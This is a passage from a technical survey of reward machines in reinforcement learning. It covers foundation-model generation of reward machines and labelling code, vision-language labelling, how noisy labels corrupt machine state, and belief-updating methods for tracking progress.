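Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, automated the programming. Their system gives foundation models (large general-purpose AI models such as GPT-4o) a written description of the task and a picture of the environment. One model drafts a reward machine and another criticises it, for several rounds. The models then produce the labelling function in the same way, as a set of short Python functions, one for each event. The prompt lists the simulator variables that the code may read. A person can replace the critic in any round.

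The system also writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". The agent receives a numerical encoding of this instruction instead of the state's number. Similar instructions have similar encodings, so an agent that has learned to fetch a key in one task can reuse the skill in another. In one test, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third task without further training. The third task combined parts of the first two.

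Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested the system in four domains:

- **MiniGrid** consists of gridworlds with keys and locked doors. On the three hardest tasks, a deep Q-network with the generated machine earned nearly perfect rewards. The same network alone, the network with a bonus for curiosity, and a language model choosing the actions itself all made no progress.
- **Craftium** is a three-dimensional world similar to Minecraft. The agent had to collect wood, stone and iron before mining a diamond. It learned the whole sequence with the machine, and made minimal progress without it.
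- **Meta-World** has a simulated robot arm. The machine led to higher success rates on most tasks than a reward given only at the end.
- **XLand-MiniGrid** generates large numbers of small tasks. A single agent maintained high performance when it trained on ten of them at once.

The results are mostly learning curves averaged over three runs. Part of the advantage comes from extra information. The labelling code reads the simulator's variables and turns them into intermediate rewards that the baselines did not receive.

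People had to correct the output in three cases. In the MiniGrid task UnlockPickup, the machine had no transition for an agent that picked up the key and then dropped it. In KeyCorridor, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. In Meta-World, the reward values encouraged the arm to grasp an object and then not move it, so a person rescaled them. Two other MiniGrid tasks and Craftium needed no correction, and nobody corrected any of the 1,000 machines for XLand-MiniGrid.

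Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared several open models on those 1,000 tasks, using another language model to judge the machines and the labelling code. Larger models' outputs were judged correct more often, and Mistral-Small was better at writing machines than labelling code. These judgements are weaker evidence than running the code and comparing its labels with correct ones, and the paper gives no accuracy figure from such a test.

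### RM-VLM: a vision-language model looks at the images

Labelling code is of little use if the simulator doesn't expose its variables or there is no simulator. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the code with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. It uses Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, both to write the reward machines and to label the images.

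The model reads all the task descriptions for an environment, proposes a shared set of propositions, and writes a reward machine for each task. It then labels images from recorded episodes by answering one question at a time, such as "Is the drawer open?" The prompt includes one example image where the answer is yes and one where it is no. The agent learns from the labelled recordings. While the agent is acting, querying the large model at every step would be too slow and expensive, so a small neural network trained to imitate its answers produces the labels instead.

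Parac, Ardon and colleagues separately tested how well the model writes reward machines. In 114 of 120 runs, it produced a machine equivalent to an expert's, and the other six machines were malformed. It worked best when it wrote a small machine for each independent subtask and a program combined them. When it wrote one large machine instead, it failed in all ten runs on three of the four robot tasks. The success rates below come from machines and propositions written by experts, so they measure the effect of the labels without any mistakes in the machines.

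| Domain | RM-VLM, range over four tasks | Best baseline on each task, range |
|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| OGBench-Scene, a simulated robot arm | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.02 to 0.73 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup, a 3D room in first-person view | 0.56 to 0.93 | 0.18 to 0.44 |

One baseline imitated the recorded behaviour. The other two applied the same vision-language model to the whole task, either to estimate progress or to detect when the task was complete. The model was more useful when it was given simple questions about single images and the reward machine tracked the history.

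Parac, Ardon and colleagues also measured the labels against the truth. In GeoGrid, 99.6% were correct. In MiniWorld-Pickup, the model found 97% of the pickups, and 99% of the pickups it reported were real. The robot scene was far more uneven:

| Proposition | Correct labels | True cases missed | False among "true" reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 98.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Window unlocked | 97.0% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
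| Drawer open | 74.6% | 9.9% | 43.7% |
| Window fully open | 59.0% | 59.7% | 57.2% |
| Cube in the drawer | 99.3% | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The locks are easy to see because a locked drawer or window has a red handle. The model did very badly at telling whether the window was fully open, which requires judging how far a panel has slid. The window was fully open in 36.1% of the images, so a labeller that always answered "no" would have been right 63.9% of the time.

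The small network that imitated these labels removed scattered mistakes but not consistent ones. Its accuracy rose to almost 100% in GeoGrid, but for the open window it was 58.3%, slightly worse than that of the original labels.

The faulty labels lowered the agent's success on one task but not on another. It opened both the drawer and the window in 98% of episodes, the same as with correct labels. It closed and locked them in 53%, compared with 97% with correct labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92% on that task with the same faulty labels. The agent also used a belief over machine states, which weighs each label by how reliable it is. When Parac, Ardon and colleagues removed this belief and treated every label as correct, success fell to 59% at opening both and 16% at closing and locking. The belief requires an estimate of how often each proposition is mislabelled, which the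 researchers obtained from episodes with correct labels. Their method therefore still needs correct labels for part of the dataset.

Labelling the images took about 30 GPU-hours for GeoGrid, 70 for the robot scene and 125 for MiniWorld-Pickup. A single training run on the recordings took between 2.5 and 8.5 GPU-hours. Each environment needs labelling only once, since all of its tasks use the same labels.

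### Wrong detections and badly chosen propositions

When the vision-language model labels a half-closed window as fully open, it makes a detection error. The proposition is the right one for the task, but the model has given it the wrong truth value. A better model or a clearer camera angle might fix this, and anyone with a set of correct labels can measure how often it happens.

An accurate label can also lead the machine to give a reward when it shouldn't. Suppose a designer wants to reward a robot for putting a component in its slot, and uses the proposition "the gripper is at the slot". If the component slips out on the way, the gripper still arrives, the label is correct, and the machine gives the reward even though the slot is empty. *SERL* assumes a rigid grip, which makes this proposition a good substitute for the real goal. A more precise position sensor would not help when that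 assumption fails.

The code that Creus Castanyer and colleagues published contains a borderline case of false detection. In one MiniGrid task, the machine gives a reward of 0.3 for an event called "entered_goal_room". The function that detects this event checks only whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid, and a comment in the code calls this an "example check". The check works on a map where the goal room fills those columns. On another map, an agent could open the last door while standing in those columns and collect the reward without entering the room. The label would be false according to the event's name, but it would correctly report the badly chosen fact that the code checks, so it would pass a test that compared labels with the agent's coordinates.

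Leaving out a proposition, such as "decoration" in the office task, has a similar effect. Finding such a fault requires comparing what the agent does with what the designer wanted. Li and colleagues make the related point that formal languages define unambiguously how propositions combine, but the propositions themselves can still be ambiguous.

### A convenient component, and a single point of failure

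Keeping the labelling function separate from the machine saves a lot of work. DeFazio and Zhang changed the robot's gait from trotting to pacing or bounding by editing the conditions on the machine's transitions, while keeping the same four foot propositions. A designer can also replace the labeller without changing the machine. On GeoGrid, Parac, Ardon and colleagues found that agents trained with labels from the vision-language model reached the same final performance as agents that used Li and colleagues' method and correct training labels.

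The separation also makes the task easier to check, since a person can read the machine's rules before training starts. However, they cannot tell from the rules whether the labels are right, and a wrong label affects the reward, the next machine state and any counterfactual updates. If several tasks use the same proposition, a fault in its detector affects all of them.

Even a low rate of labelling errors can often put a reward machine in the wrong state. In another GeoGrid experiment, Parac, Ardon and colleagues started from correct labels and flipped each proposition with a probability of 2%. On the task of visiting all six objects, a machine that used these labels without accounting for possible errors entered a wrong state in 46% of episodes. When the flip probability was 5%, this happened in 75% of episodes.

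Designers can limit the damage by giving the AI model's judgements a smaller role. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model to pick which image is closer to the goal, but uses its answers only for reward shaping. Wrong answers may slow the agent down, but they do not change which policy is best, because the main reward comes from elsewhere. A reward machine that gets its labels from such a model has no separate source of reward.

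## Why can one wrong label do lasting damage?

A reward machine computes its next state only from its current state and the latest label. If a wrong label causes a wrong transition, the next update starts from the wrong state. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that an error in one estimate of the machine state propagates to all later ones. The machine may still finish the episode in the wrong state even if every later label is correct, because a correct label covers only the step that has just happened.

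A wrong reading in an ordinary observation usually does much less damage. In the successful episode from the first section, the agent delivers the coffee in four steps and the return is 0.729. Suppose its position sensor gives the wrong square once, and the agent steps the wrong way. The next reading is correct, so the agent walks back and arrives two steps late, with a return of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The misreading can do more harm if the wrong step breaks a decoration, but the sensor's error still lasts only one step.

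Any agent with a memory can store a wrong label. An agent that remembers only its last ten observations loses the label after ten steps, along with everything else from that time. A reward machine can keep a coffee detection in its state for three hundred steps, whether or not the detection was correct.

### Four faulty coffee deliveries

In the coffee task, different labelling errors can have very different effects. Suppose an agent has learned the best policy with correct labels and starts at (4, 6) again, with the coffee machine one square to the left and the office two squares down. One label in the episode is now wrong, and the reward machine computes the reward from the labels it receives. The last column gives the return the same steps would earn with correct labels.

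| Error | Effect on the machine | What the agent does | Return recorded | Return with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | u₀ to u₁ at the coffee machine | Fetches the coffee and delivers it in 4 steps | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| False coffee detection on the starting square | Moves to u₁ before the first step | Goes straight to the office without coffee, in 2 steps | 0.9 | 0 |
| Missed coffee detection at (3, 6) | Stays in u₀ | Steps off the square and back on, then delivers in 6 steps | 0.59 | 0.59 |
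| False decoration detection at (4, 5), with coffee | Moves to the terminal state | Nothing more, since the episode is over | 0 | 0 |
| Missed decoration detection, with coffee | Stays in u₁ | Steps back off the decoration and delivers in 6 steps | 0.59 | 0 |

The agent earns more from the false coffee detection than from a real delivery because it saves a trip. The reward machine has no rule leading from u₁ back to u₀, so its state would become correct only if the agent later visited a real coffee machine, which an agent in u₁ has no reason to do.

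After the missed coffee detection, the agent has the coffee but acts as if it didn't. It has probably never acted from this product state, since a correct label moves the reward machine to u₁ whenever the agent arrives at the coffee machine. With plain Q-learning, the values there may still be the initial ones, so the agent's first move would be arbitrary. Counterfactual experience would have updated them. Either way, the agent can soon return to the square, where the detector may label the coffee correctly. If the detector misses this coffee machine every time, the agent may keep stepping on and off the square until time runs out.

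The false decoration detection ends the episode one step before the agent would have earned the reward, so no later label can correct the error.

A trained agent normally avoids decorations, so the last row assumes that it takes a random exploratory step onto one beside its route. The detector should output the decoration label only on that step. If it misses the decoration then, no later label shows that anything broke, and the machine gives the full reward for the delivery.

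### How errors accumulate

Long episodes give a detector many chances to be wrong. If each step has a probability e of a false detection that causes a wrong transition, the probability of at least one within T steps is

1 − (1 − e)ᵀ

For e = 1% and T = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. To keep the risk below 5% over the same 100 steps, e would have to be about 0.05%, or one false detection in roughly 2,000 steps. The relevant rate depends on the machine state. In u₀, a false report of mail does nothing, but a false report of coffee or a decoration causes a transition. If each of these two has an independent 1% chance at every step, the probability of at least one within 100 steps rises to 87%.

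The more events a task requires, the more likely the detector is to miss at least one. If it registers each event with probability d, it registers all n events on a single pass with probability dⁿ. For d = 0.8 and five events, this is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. Missed detections do much less harm when the agent can repeat each event until the detector registers it. Each event then takes an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts, so the task takes an average of 6.25 attempts instead of five.

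A detector can look accurate and still produce many false reports if the event is rare. Parac and colleagues work out an example for the office map, where two of the 108 squares have a coffee machine. Their sensor is right 99% of the time, both on squares with coffee and on squares without. For an agent equally likely to be on any square, the probability that a coffee report is true is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 65%

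An ordinary reward machine moves to u₁ on every such report, and about a third of the time it is wrong to do so.

The formulas for T steps and for n events assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step or event does not change the chance of a mistake at another. But real detectors often fail repeatedly in the same situation. In Li and colleagues' example, a mining robot that cannot reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite digs repeatedly at a square that it estimates has a 30% chance of containing gold. Treating the digs as independent gives a probability of 1 − 0.7ᵏ of having found gold after k digs, which is 51% after two and 97% after ten. The correct probability stays at 30%, because every dig is at the same square, which either contains gold or doesn't.

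Unless errors are assumed to be independent, the error rates give only wide bounds on the probability of an error in an episode. With a false-detection rate of 1% per step, the probability of at least one false detection in 100 steps can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. With a detection rate of 0.8, the probability of registering all five events can be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if, for example, the camera works perfectly in four episodes out of five and detects nothing in the fifth. Repeating an event would not help in that fifth episode.

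### Wrong memory and wrong reward

Papers on noisy labels often use the same name for two problems. In one, the agent receives the true reward from another source, and the faulty labels affect only its record of its progress. In the other, the reward itself comes from the faulty labels.

The 2024 paper by Li and colleagues deals with the first problem. A correct labelling function determines the rewards during training, but the agent cannot see its labels and has to estimate the machine state from an imperfect detector. An earlier version, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), describes how this can go wrong in the mining task, where the robot must take gold to a depot and the episode ends when it gets there. A false detection of gold can send the robot to the depot too early, so that it fails the task and receives no reward. The missing reward gives it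 a chance to learn from the failure, perhaps to dig at several squares before it leaves.

In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues compute the reward from the vision-language model's labels, so their method has the second problem. If a false label marks the task as complete, the agent receives the reward without completing it.

The agent learns different things from the true reward and from a reward computed from the labels. Suppose the machine is in u₁ and the agent moves from (4, 5) into the office, but the coffee detection was false in 35% of such cases. The true reward for this move averages 0.65. Because the same product state and action sometimes yield 1 and sometimes 0, the reward is no longer Markovian over the pairs that the agent sees. This makes learning harder, but it also gives the agent evidence that u₁ is unreliable. If the reward comes from the labels, it is 1 every time the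 detector reports the office. The agent can learn this reward easily, but nothing in it indicates that 35% of the deliveries had no coffee. A learning curve based on these rewards would show success, so a designer needs some correct labels, or a person watching, to find the fault.

Some methods combine the two. Parac and colleagues calculate rewards from uncertain labels but assume that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal. They consider this reasonable when a supervisor, such as a human, can judge whether the task is complete. Under this assumption, falsely detecting a decoration could not end a delivery early, but it could still corrupt the agent's record of its progress.

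After training, the policy is fixed and the agent no longer learns from rewards. A wrong label can then affect the agent's actions only by changing the reward machine's state, regardless of how the agent was trained.

### One wrong label in every machine state

Toro Icarte and colleagues use counterfactual experience, which applies one label to learning updates for every machine state. This spreads an error further, because a wrong label that has no effect in the machine's actual state can still corrupt the update for another.

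By the end of the worked example in the second section, the agent had walked down to the office twice without coffee, and the value of "down" at ⟨(4, 6), u₁⟩ was 0.225. Now suppose this agent, still without coffee, steps right from (4, 6) onto a bare square and the detector falsely reports the office. The learning rate is again 0.5, and "right" has a value of 0 in both machine states.

| Machine state in the update | Next machine state | Reward | New Q-value of "right" at (4, 6) |
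|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, the actual one | u₀ | 0 | 0 |
| u₁, counterfactual | terminal | 1 | 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 |

The error doesn't affect the reward machine, since u₀ has no rule for the office. It would have no effect with plain Q-learning, but with counterfactual experience, "right" now has a higher value than "down" in u₁. When the agent is next at (4, 6) with coffee, it will therefore tend to walk away from the office.

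The effect of a correct label spreads in the same way. If the agent steps right again and the label is correctly empty, the value of "right" in u₁ falls to 0.25. After another correct label it falls to 0.125, below the value of "down". This assumes that the agent has not yet learned anything about the bare square in u₁. The agent can make these corrections without carrying coffee, but only if it repeats the step. If the detector makes the same mistake every time, repeating the step reinforces the error. The Q-values also carry over between episodes, unlike the machine state, which resets at the start of each one.

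With this method, a wrong label can make rewards wrong as well as memory. The environment can give a true reward only for what actually happened. With a simple reward machine, the rewards for the other machine states must come from the label. An agent that receives correct rewards for its real experience may therefore still learn from incorrect counterfactual rewards.

### Which machines can recover?

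A reward machine can recover from a missed detection if it stays in the same state and the event can happen again, as when the agent returns to a coffee machine that is still there. A miss is harder to recover from when the event can happen only once. In the MiniWorld-Pickup environment that Parac, Ardon and colleagues use, a proposition such as "a red object was just picked up" is true for a single step, and the object then disappears. If the detector misses the pickup of the only red box, a reward machine waiting for that box cannot advance.

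Their robot environment mostly uses properties that stay true until something changes them, such as "the drawer is open". If its errors were independent, a detector that registers an open drawer 80% of the time would miss it three steps in a row with a probability of only 0.2³ = 0.8%. This persistence does not help with false detections. Every step while the drawer is closed can produce a false report, and a single one does lasting damage if it leads to a terminal state.

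Loops limit how long a false detection matters. Suppose the agent must patrol A, B, C and D repeatedly, and the detector falsely reports B while the agent is on its way there from A. The machine advances to its next state and the agent heads for C, so the agent may skip B on that lap. Once the agent has passed C and D, the machine is back at the start of the loop and in the correct state, so the next lap is unaffected, although the agent may have received a reward it did not earn.

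Other machines have backward edges, which are transitions to an earlier stage. Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on the cookie task from the second section. If the agent presses the button again before eating the cookie, the old cookie disappears and a new one appears at random in one of the two rooms. A machine for this task needs to return to the stage where the cookie could be in either room, so pressing the button can also clear an earlier mistake about the cookie's location. However, a policy trained only on correct labels may not press the button again. With noisy labels, some agents ran out of time, which was the only way to fail this task.

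Machines that commit to one branch are harder to correct. In SymbolWorld, another of Nodari and Cerutti's tests, each episode starts with a symbol and sometimes an arrow, which indicate which symbol the agent must reach and in which room. If the first label contains the wrong symbol, the machine enters the branch for a different goal, and the agent will fail even if every later label is correct. In the experiments, all failures came from reaching the wrong symbol. Failed episodes took about as many steps as successful ones, which suggests the agents were efficiently pursuing the wrong goal.

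Random noise rarely corrupts such a critical label, but an attacker could target it. Nodari's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), found that removing events from the labels could make trained agents fail, though it took a lot of tampering.

The machine cannot recover from a wrong label that sends it into an absorbing state, because it can never leave that state. Terminal states are the most obvious example. In the 2018 version of the reward machine for the coffee task, the absorbing state did not end the episode, so after a false decoration detection the agent would have kept walking around the office with the coffee but earned no reward for delivering it.

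A designer can make a wrong transition less likely by building physical constraints into the machine. Parac, Ardon and colleagues do this with preconditions. A locked drawer cannot open, so their machine must register that the drawer is unlocked before a report that it is open can complete the task. A single false report of an open drawer is then not enough to complete it. But the machine now depends on another label, so if the detector misses that the drawer is unlocked, a correct report that it is open has no effect either.

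Adding a backward edge to the coffee machine would require similar care. With a new proposition, "the agent's hands are empty", the machine could return from u₁ to u₀ after a false coffee detection. But a false report of empty hands would also return it to u₀ after a real pickup, and the agent would go back for a second cup.

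## Can an agent keep track of its progress when labels are noisy?

An agent that knows its labels may be wrong can treat the machine state as hidden and estimate it, instead of accepting the state the labels lead to. Li and colleagues set out this approach in their 2022 workshop paper, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, and extended it in 2024. Both papers compare several ways to estimate the state, and the most obvious ones can fail badly.

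### The machine state as a hidden variable

With correct labels, the agent always knows the product state ⟨s, u⟩. Li and colleagues keep the same product states, transitions and rewards, but hide u from the agent. This turns the task into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for problems where the agent sees only part of the state. In the 2024 paper, part of the environment state may be hidden too. The agent then receives an observation o, such as a camera image, and must rely on its history of observations and actions, h = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ).

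The agent has what Li and colleagues call an abstraction model in place of the correct labelling function. An abstraction model is any detector that takes the history and outputs useful information, such as a label, a probability for each possible label, or a guess at the machine state.

| Information | In training | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and past actions | Yes | Yes |
| The detector's output | Yes | Yes |
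| True rewards | Yes | No |
| Correct labels and machine states | Only as training data for the detector | No |

The detector computes its output from a history that the agent already has, so it adds no information. Li and colleagues prove that replacing one detector with another leaves the best possible behaviour unchanged. A good detector helps because it makes that behaviour easier to learn. (A physical sensor with random noise of its own does add information, so its readings would count as observations.)

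They also prove that if the agent sees the full environment state, hiding the correct labels does not change the best possible behaviour. In the office gridworld, for instance, the agent's square determines the label. An agent with a memory could learn from the true rewards which squares have coffee, and ignore the sensor.

Correct labels can matter a great deal in a partly hidden environment. Suppose the environment stays in one of two states for a whole episode, the agent's observation is the same in both, and the agent earns a reward by choosing whichever of two actions matches the state. If a proposition is true in only one of the states, an agent that receives correct labels knows the right action after one step. Without them, it can only guess and will be right half the time.

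### Three ways to estimate the machine state

**Trust the most likely label.** Li and colleagues call this method Naive. The detector outputs one label L̂ₜ at each step, and the reward machine runs on it as if it were correct:

ûₜ = δᵤ(ûₜ₋₁, L̂ₜ)

If the detector outputs probabilities, the agent treats a proposition as true when its probability is at least 50%. The agent's estimate is always a single machine state, so it has no record of how uncertain that estimate is.

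**Update a belief from each label independently.** In independent belief updating (IBU), the agent keeps a belief b, which gives a probability for each machine state. At the start, all the probability is on u₀. At each step, the detector gives a probability Prₜ(σ) for every possible label σ, and the new belief is

bₜ(u) = Σ bₜ₋₁(u′) · Prₜ(σ), summed over all pairs (u′, σ) with δᵤ(u′, σ) = u

For each machine state u′ the agent might have been in, and each label σ that might be correct, the agent looks up which state the machine would move to. It multiplies the probabilities of u′ and σ and adds the result to that state's total. These totals form the agent's belief, which the policy takes as an input in place of the machine state.

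**Temporal dependency modelling (TDM)**, as Li and colleagues call it, uses a model, typically a recurrent neural network, to predict the probability of each machine state from the whole history. The agent therefore no longer has to run the machine on uncertain labels. The model is trained on recorded episodes that include the correct machine state at every step, so it can learn which observations are separate pieces of evidence and which are repeats of the same one. In an early version, which the 2022 paper called "reward machine state modelling", the predictor was trained alongside the policy.

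### The coffee sensor

The coffee sensor from the previous section shows how independent updating can mislead an agent. Its sensitivity (accuracy on squares with coffee) and specificity (accuracy on other squares) are both 99%. One detection raises the probability of coffee from 2/108 to 65%, and a failure to detect coffee lowers it to about 0.02%.

Parac and colleagues follow an agent that starts at (4, 6), moves left to (3, 6), and then keeps trying to move left but stays in that square. The sensor reports coffee each time.

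| Step | Sensor | Belief in u₀ (no coffee) | Belief in u₁ (has coffee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | Coffee | 0.3486 | 0.6513 |
| 2 | Coffee | 0.1215 | 0.8783 |
| 3 | Coffee | 0.0424 | 0.9573 |

The tiny remainder is the probability that the office sensor missed the office and the task is already over. Each detection moves about 65% of the remaining belief in u₀ to u₁, so after three detections the agent is 96% sure that it has coffee.

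The right answer depends on why the sensor reported coffee. If the sensor mistakes a water cooler on that square for a coffee machine every time, the second and third detections add no information, and the probability should stay at 65%. If the sensor's errors are independent from one reading to the next, two detections on one square are much stronger evidence than the table suggests. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 99² × 2/106, or about 185 to 1, a probability of 99.5%.

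The update's 88% is wrong in both cases. It would be right if the agent had visited two different squares, each with its own 65% chance of having coffee. The formula treats every label as evidence about a new event, even when the agent has not moved.

Getting no reports from the sensor has a similar effect. If the agent stands on one bare square for 500 steps without a report, its belief that it has coffee still rises to 1 − 0.99981⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 9%.

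In a gridworld, the agent can prevent this by updating its belief only the first time it tests each square. The belief of the agent at (3, 6) would then stay at 65%. Li and colleagues used this rule in their mining task, but noted that it does not extend to environments with infinitely many states. Two camera images of the same coffee machine are rarely identical, so the agent would need a way to tell that they show the same machine.

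### When each method is sound

Li and colleagues compare the methods in theory by asking whether each could work with an ideal detector. They call a method *consistent* if there is some detector with which it produces the correct belief, Pr(uₜ | hₜ), for every possible history.

| Method | What the detector outputs | Consistent if the agent sees the full state | Consistent if part of the state is hidden |
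|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | One label | Yes | Not always |
| Independent belief updating | A probability for each label | Yes | Not always |
| Temporal dependency modelling | A probability for each machine state | Yes | Yes |

When the agent sees the full state, a perfect detector is possible, and with perfect labels all three methods track the reward machine exactly. This guarantee is weak for a real detector, because it means only that a better detector would solve the problem. The coffee sensor still misleads an agent that knows exactly where it is.

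Li and colleagues use small counterexamples for the hidden case. Suppose the environment is in state A or state B for the whole episode, with equal probability, and the machine moves from u₀ to u₁ if the environment is in A. If the observations never reveal the state, the correct probability that the machine is in u₁ is 50% from then on. Naive tracks only one machine state, so it cannot represent this uncertainty.

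For independent updating, suppose each observation has a 50% chance of revealing the state. The first observation reveals nothing, so the agent assigns u₁ a probability of 50%. The second reveals that the environment is in B and has been all along, so the correct probability of u₁ is now zero. But the formula can only move probability along the machine's transitions, and no transition leads out of u₁. The agent's belief in u₁ therefore stays at 50% or more, whatever the detector outputs.

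Temporal dependency modelling is consistent almost by definition, since the ideal predictor outputs the correct belief. The 2022 paper also shows that if the predictor and the policy both reach their global optimum, and every possible history can occur during training, the two together are optimal. Neural networks are not guaranteed to reach a global optimum, so this result shows that the training objectives are the right ones, but not that training will achieve them.

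### What the agents did

In the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues first tested the methods in the mining task from the previous section. Each move carries a penalty of 0.05, so the robot cannot simply dig everywhere. They set the detector's probabilities by hand and varied how far they were from the truth. Thresholding at 50% worked well if every square's probability fell on the correct side, and failed if even one did not. Independent updating did poorly overall, usually because the robot repeatedly dug in the same square. The version that updated only once per square was much more robust.

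The 2024 experiments used four environments:

- **Gold Mining** is a version of the same task. Four squares contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, including one that the detector rates as 60% likely to be gold.
- **Traffic Light** is a gridworld in which the agent drives through an intersection to collect a package, then returns home. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through. Running a red light brings a penalty, but only when the agent gets home.
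- **Kitchen** is a gridworld in which the agent must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one in three chance of being done already, and the agent can't tell until it enters the kitchen.
- **Colour Matching** has a simulated robot car that reads the name of a colour, touches the pillar of that colour and then enters a portal. There are 18 possible colours.

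In Gold Mining, the researchers again wrote the detectors by hand, and for TDM they used the rule of updating once per square. In the other three environments, they trained neural networks on 2,000 recorded episodes of random behaviour with correct labels and machine states. The episodes came to 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. All the methods used the same data.

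There were two baselines. An "oracle" agent received the correct labels, which gives an upper limit on performance. A "memory-only" agent did not use the reward machine, and in the three larger environments it was PPO with a recurrent network. Li and colleagues report the results as learning curves averaged over eight runs. TDM learned about as fast as the oracle and reached similar final performance in all four environments. The memory-only agent made little progress in any of them. The results of the other two methods depended on the environment, and the agents' behaviour shows why:

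| Environment | Naive | Independent belief updating | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs at the 60% pyrite square, then goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly at the same squares | Digs at several squares |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |
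| Colour Matching | Completes the task | Completes the task | Completes the task |

In Traffic Light, the light is red about 36% of the time, so an agent that reverses through without looking has probably not run a red light. Naive treats the more likely outcome as certain and records no violation. Its estimate of the machine state is then the same after a blind crossing as after a safe one, so the agent has little basis for connecting the later penalty with the crossing that caused it. Independent updating records a substantial probability of a violation, and the agent learns to face the light and wait.

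The Kitchen results show the opposite. While the agent is outside the kitchen, the correct probability that a given chore is done stays at 1/3. Independent updating treats each step as a new chance for the chore to be done, so after t steps the belief is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, which is 98% after ten steps. The belief that all three chores are done is then about 95%, when it should be 1/27, or about 4%. The agent therefore has no reason to go in. More data would not have helped, since Li and colleagues kept training the detectors while the agents learned, in both Kitchen and Traffic Light.

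Naive succeeded in the kitchen partly by luck. Each chore had a 1/3 probability of starting out done, which is below the threshold, so Naive assumed that no chore was done. This was often wrong, but it sent the agent into the kitchen, where it could see what needed doing. If the probability had been 2/3, the same rule would have assumed that there was nothing to do.

In Colour Matching, all three methods worked, even though only TDM estimated the machine state accurately in recorded episodes of random behaviour. The detectors were least certain when the car was near the maximum distance that counts as touching a pillar. A trained agent can avoid this uncertainty by driving closer. So an agent can sometimes make up for a poor detector by choosing situations in which the detector is reliable.

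Li and colleagues also measured the estimates separately from the policies, using 100 recorded episodes in each environment. They scored each method by how much probability it gave to the true machine state, and TDM did best in every environment.

### GPT-4o as a labeller

The detectors in these experiments needed thousands of correctly labelled steps. Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, without training it for the task. They gave it a picture of the Traffic Light grid, with the agent shown as a red triangle, and asked it to name the colour of the triangle's cell in one word. That colour indicates whether the agent is at the package, at home or at a red light.

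Over the 100 recorded episodes, Naive and independent updating estimated the machine state nearly as accurately with GPT-4o's labels as with those from the trained detectors, and far more accurately than with those from a network with random weights. The test was easy for a vision model because the picture was a clean drawing with flat colours. No agent learned a policy from the labels. GPT-4o also could not solve the problem that makes Traffic Light hard, which is that the picture does not show the light's colour when the agent reverses.

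TDM was not part of this test. A general-purpose model can answer questions about propositions, but TDM needs a predictor for the states of one particular reward machine.

### Doing without a task-specific predictor

According to Li and colleagues, the main limitation of TDM is that each new machine needs a new predictor and recorded episodes with that machine's correct states. A coffee detector works for every task that involves coffee, but a model that predicts the states of the coffee-and-mail machine can't be used for a patrol task. If an important transition rarely occurs in the recordings, the predictor may never learn to recognise it, and Li and colleagues warn that deploying such a predictor could lead to poor outcomes.

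*Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, a follow-up by Li and colleagues, avoids this drawback by going back to the simplest method. Parac, Ardon and colleagues point out that the agent treats the predicted labels as correct when it tracks the machine state.

Parac and colleagues use independent belief updating in a method that also learns the reward machine from noisy labels. Belief updating has no threshold to set, and they find it less brittle than using a threshold. In one test on the coffee task, every detection was 80% likely to be true. A threshold of 70% worked well, but a threshold of 90% rejected every detection, so the agent could not learn anything.

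They also compute the reward from the belief. At each step, the agent receives the increase in its belief that the task is complete, minus the increase in its belief that the task has failed. If an agent with a 65% belief in u₁ enters the office and the sensor is certain about the office, the reward is 0.65. This equals the average true reward if the 65% is right. If repeated detections have pushed the belief to 96%, the reward for the same step is 0.96.

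Parac and colleagues acknowledge the problem of repeated detections but report that it had little practical effect in their experiments. Most of those experiments used simulated sensors with a fixed accuracy, but one used trained linear classifiers, which are more likely to repeat a mistake in the same place. These classifiers were also inaccurate on some propositions, especially decorations. Agents using them fell short of the best performance even with a correct, handwritten reward machine. The test does not show how much of this shortfall came from mistakes being repeated and how much from their being frequent.

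RM-VLM keeps the belief but gives it more information. It uses the detector's error rates and a prior P(L | u), which states how likely each label L is to be true when the machine is in state u. If the detector reports L̃, the new belief is

bₜ(u′) ∝ Σᵤ bₜ₋₁(u) · Σ P(L | u) · P(L̃ | L), where the second sum covers every label L with δᵤ(u, L) = u′

The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This rescaling lets the agent lower a probability it had raised earlier, which independent updating cannot do. Suppose the agent assigns some probability that the drawer is unlocked, and the next few labels indicate that it is locked. Those labels would be unlikely if the machine were in the "unlocked" state, so the probability of that state falls.

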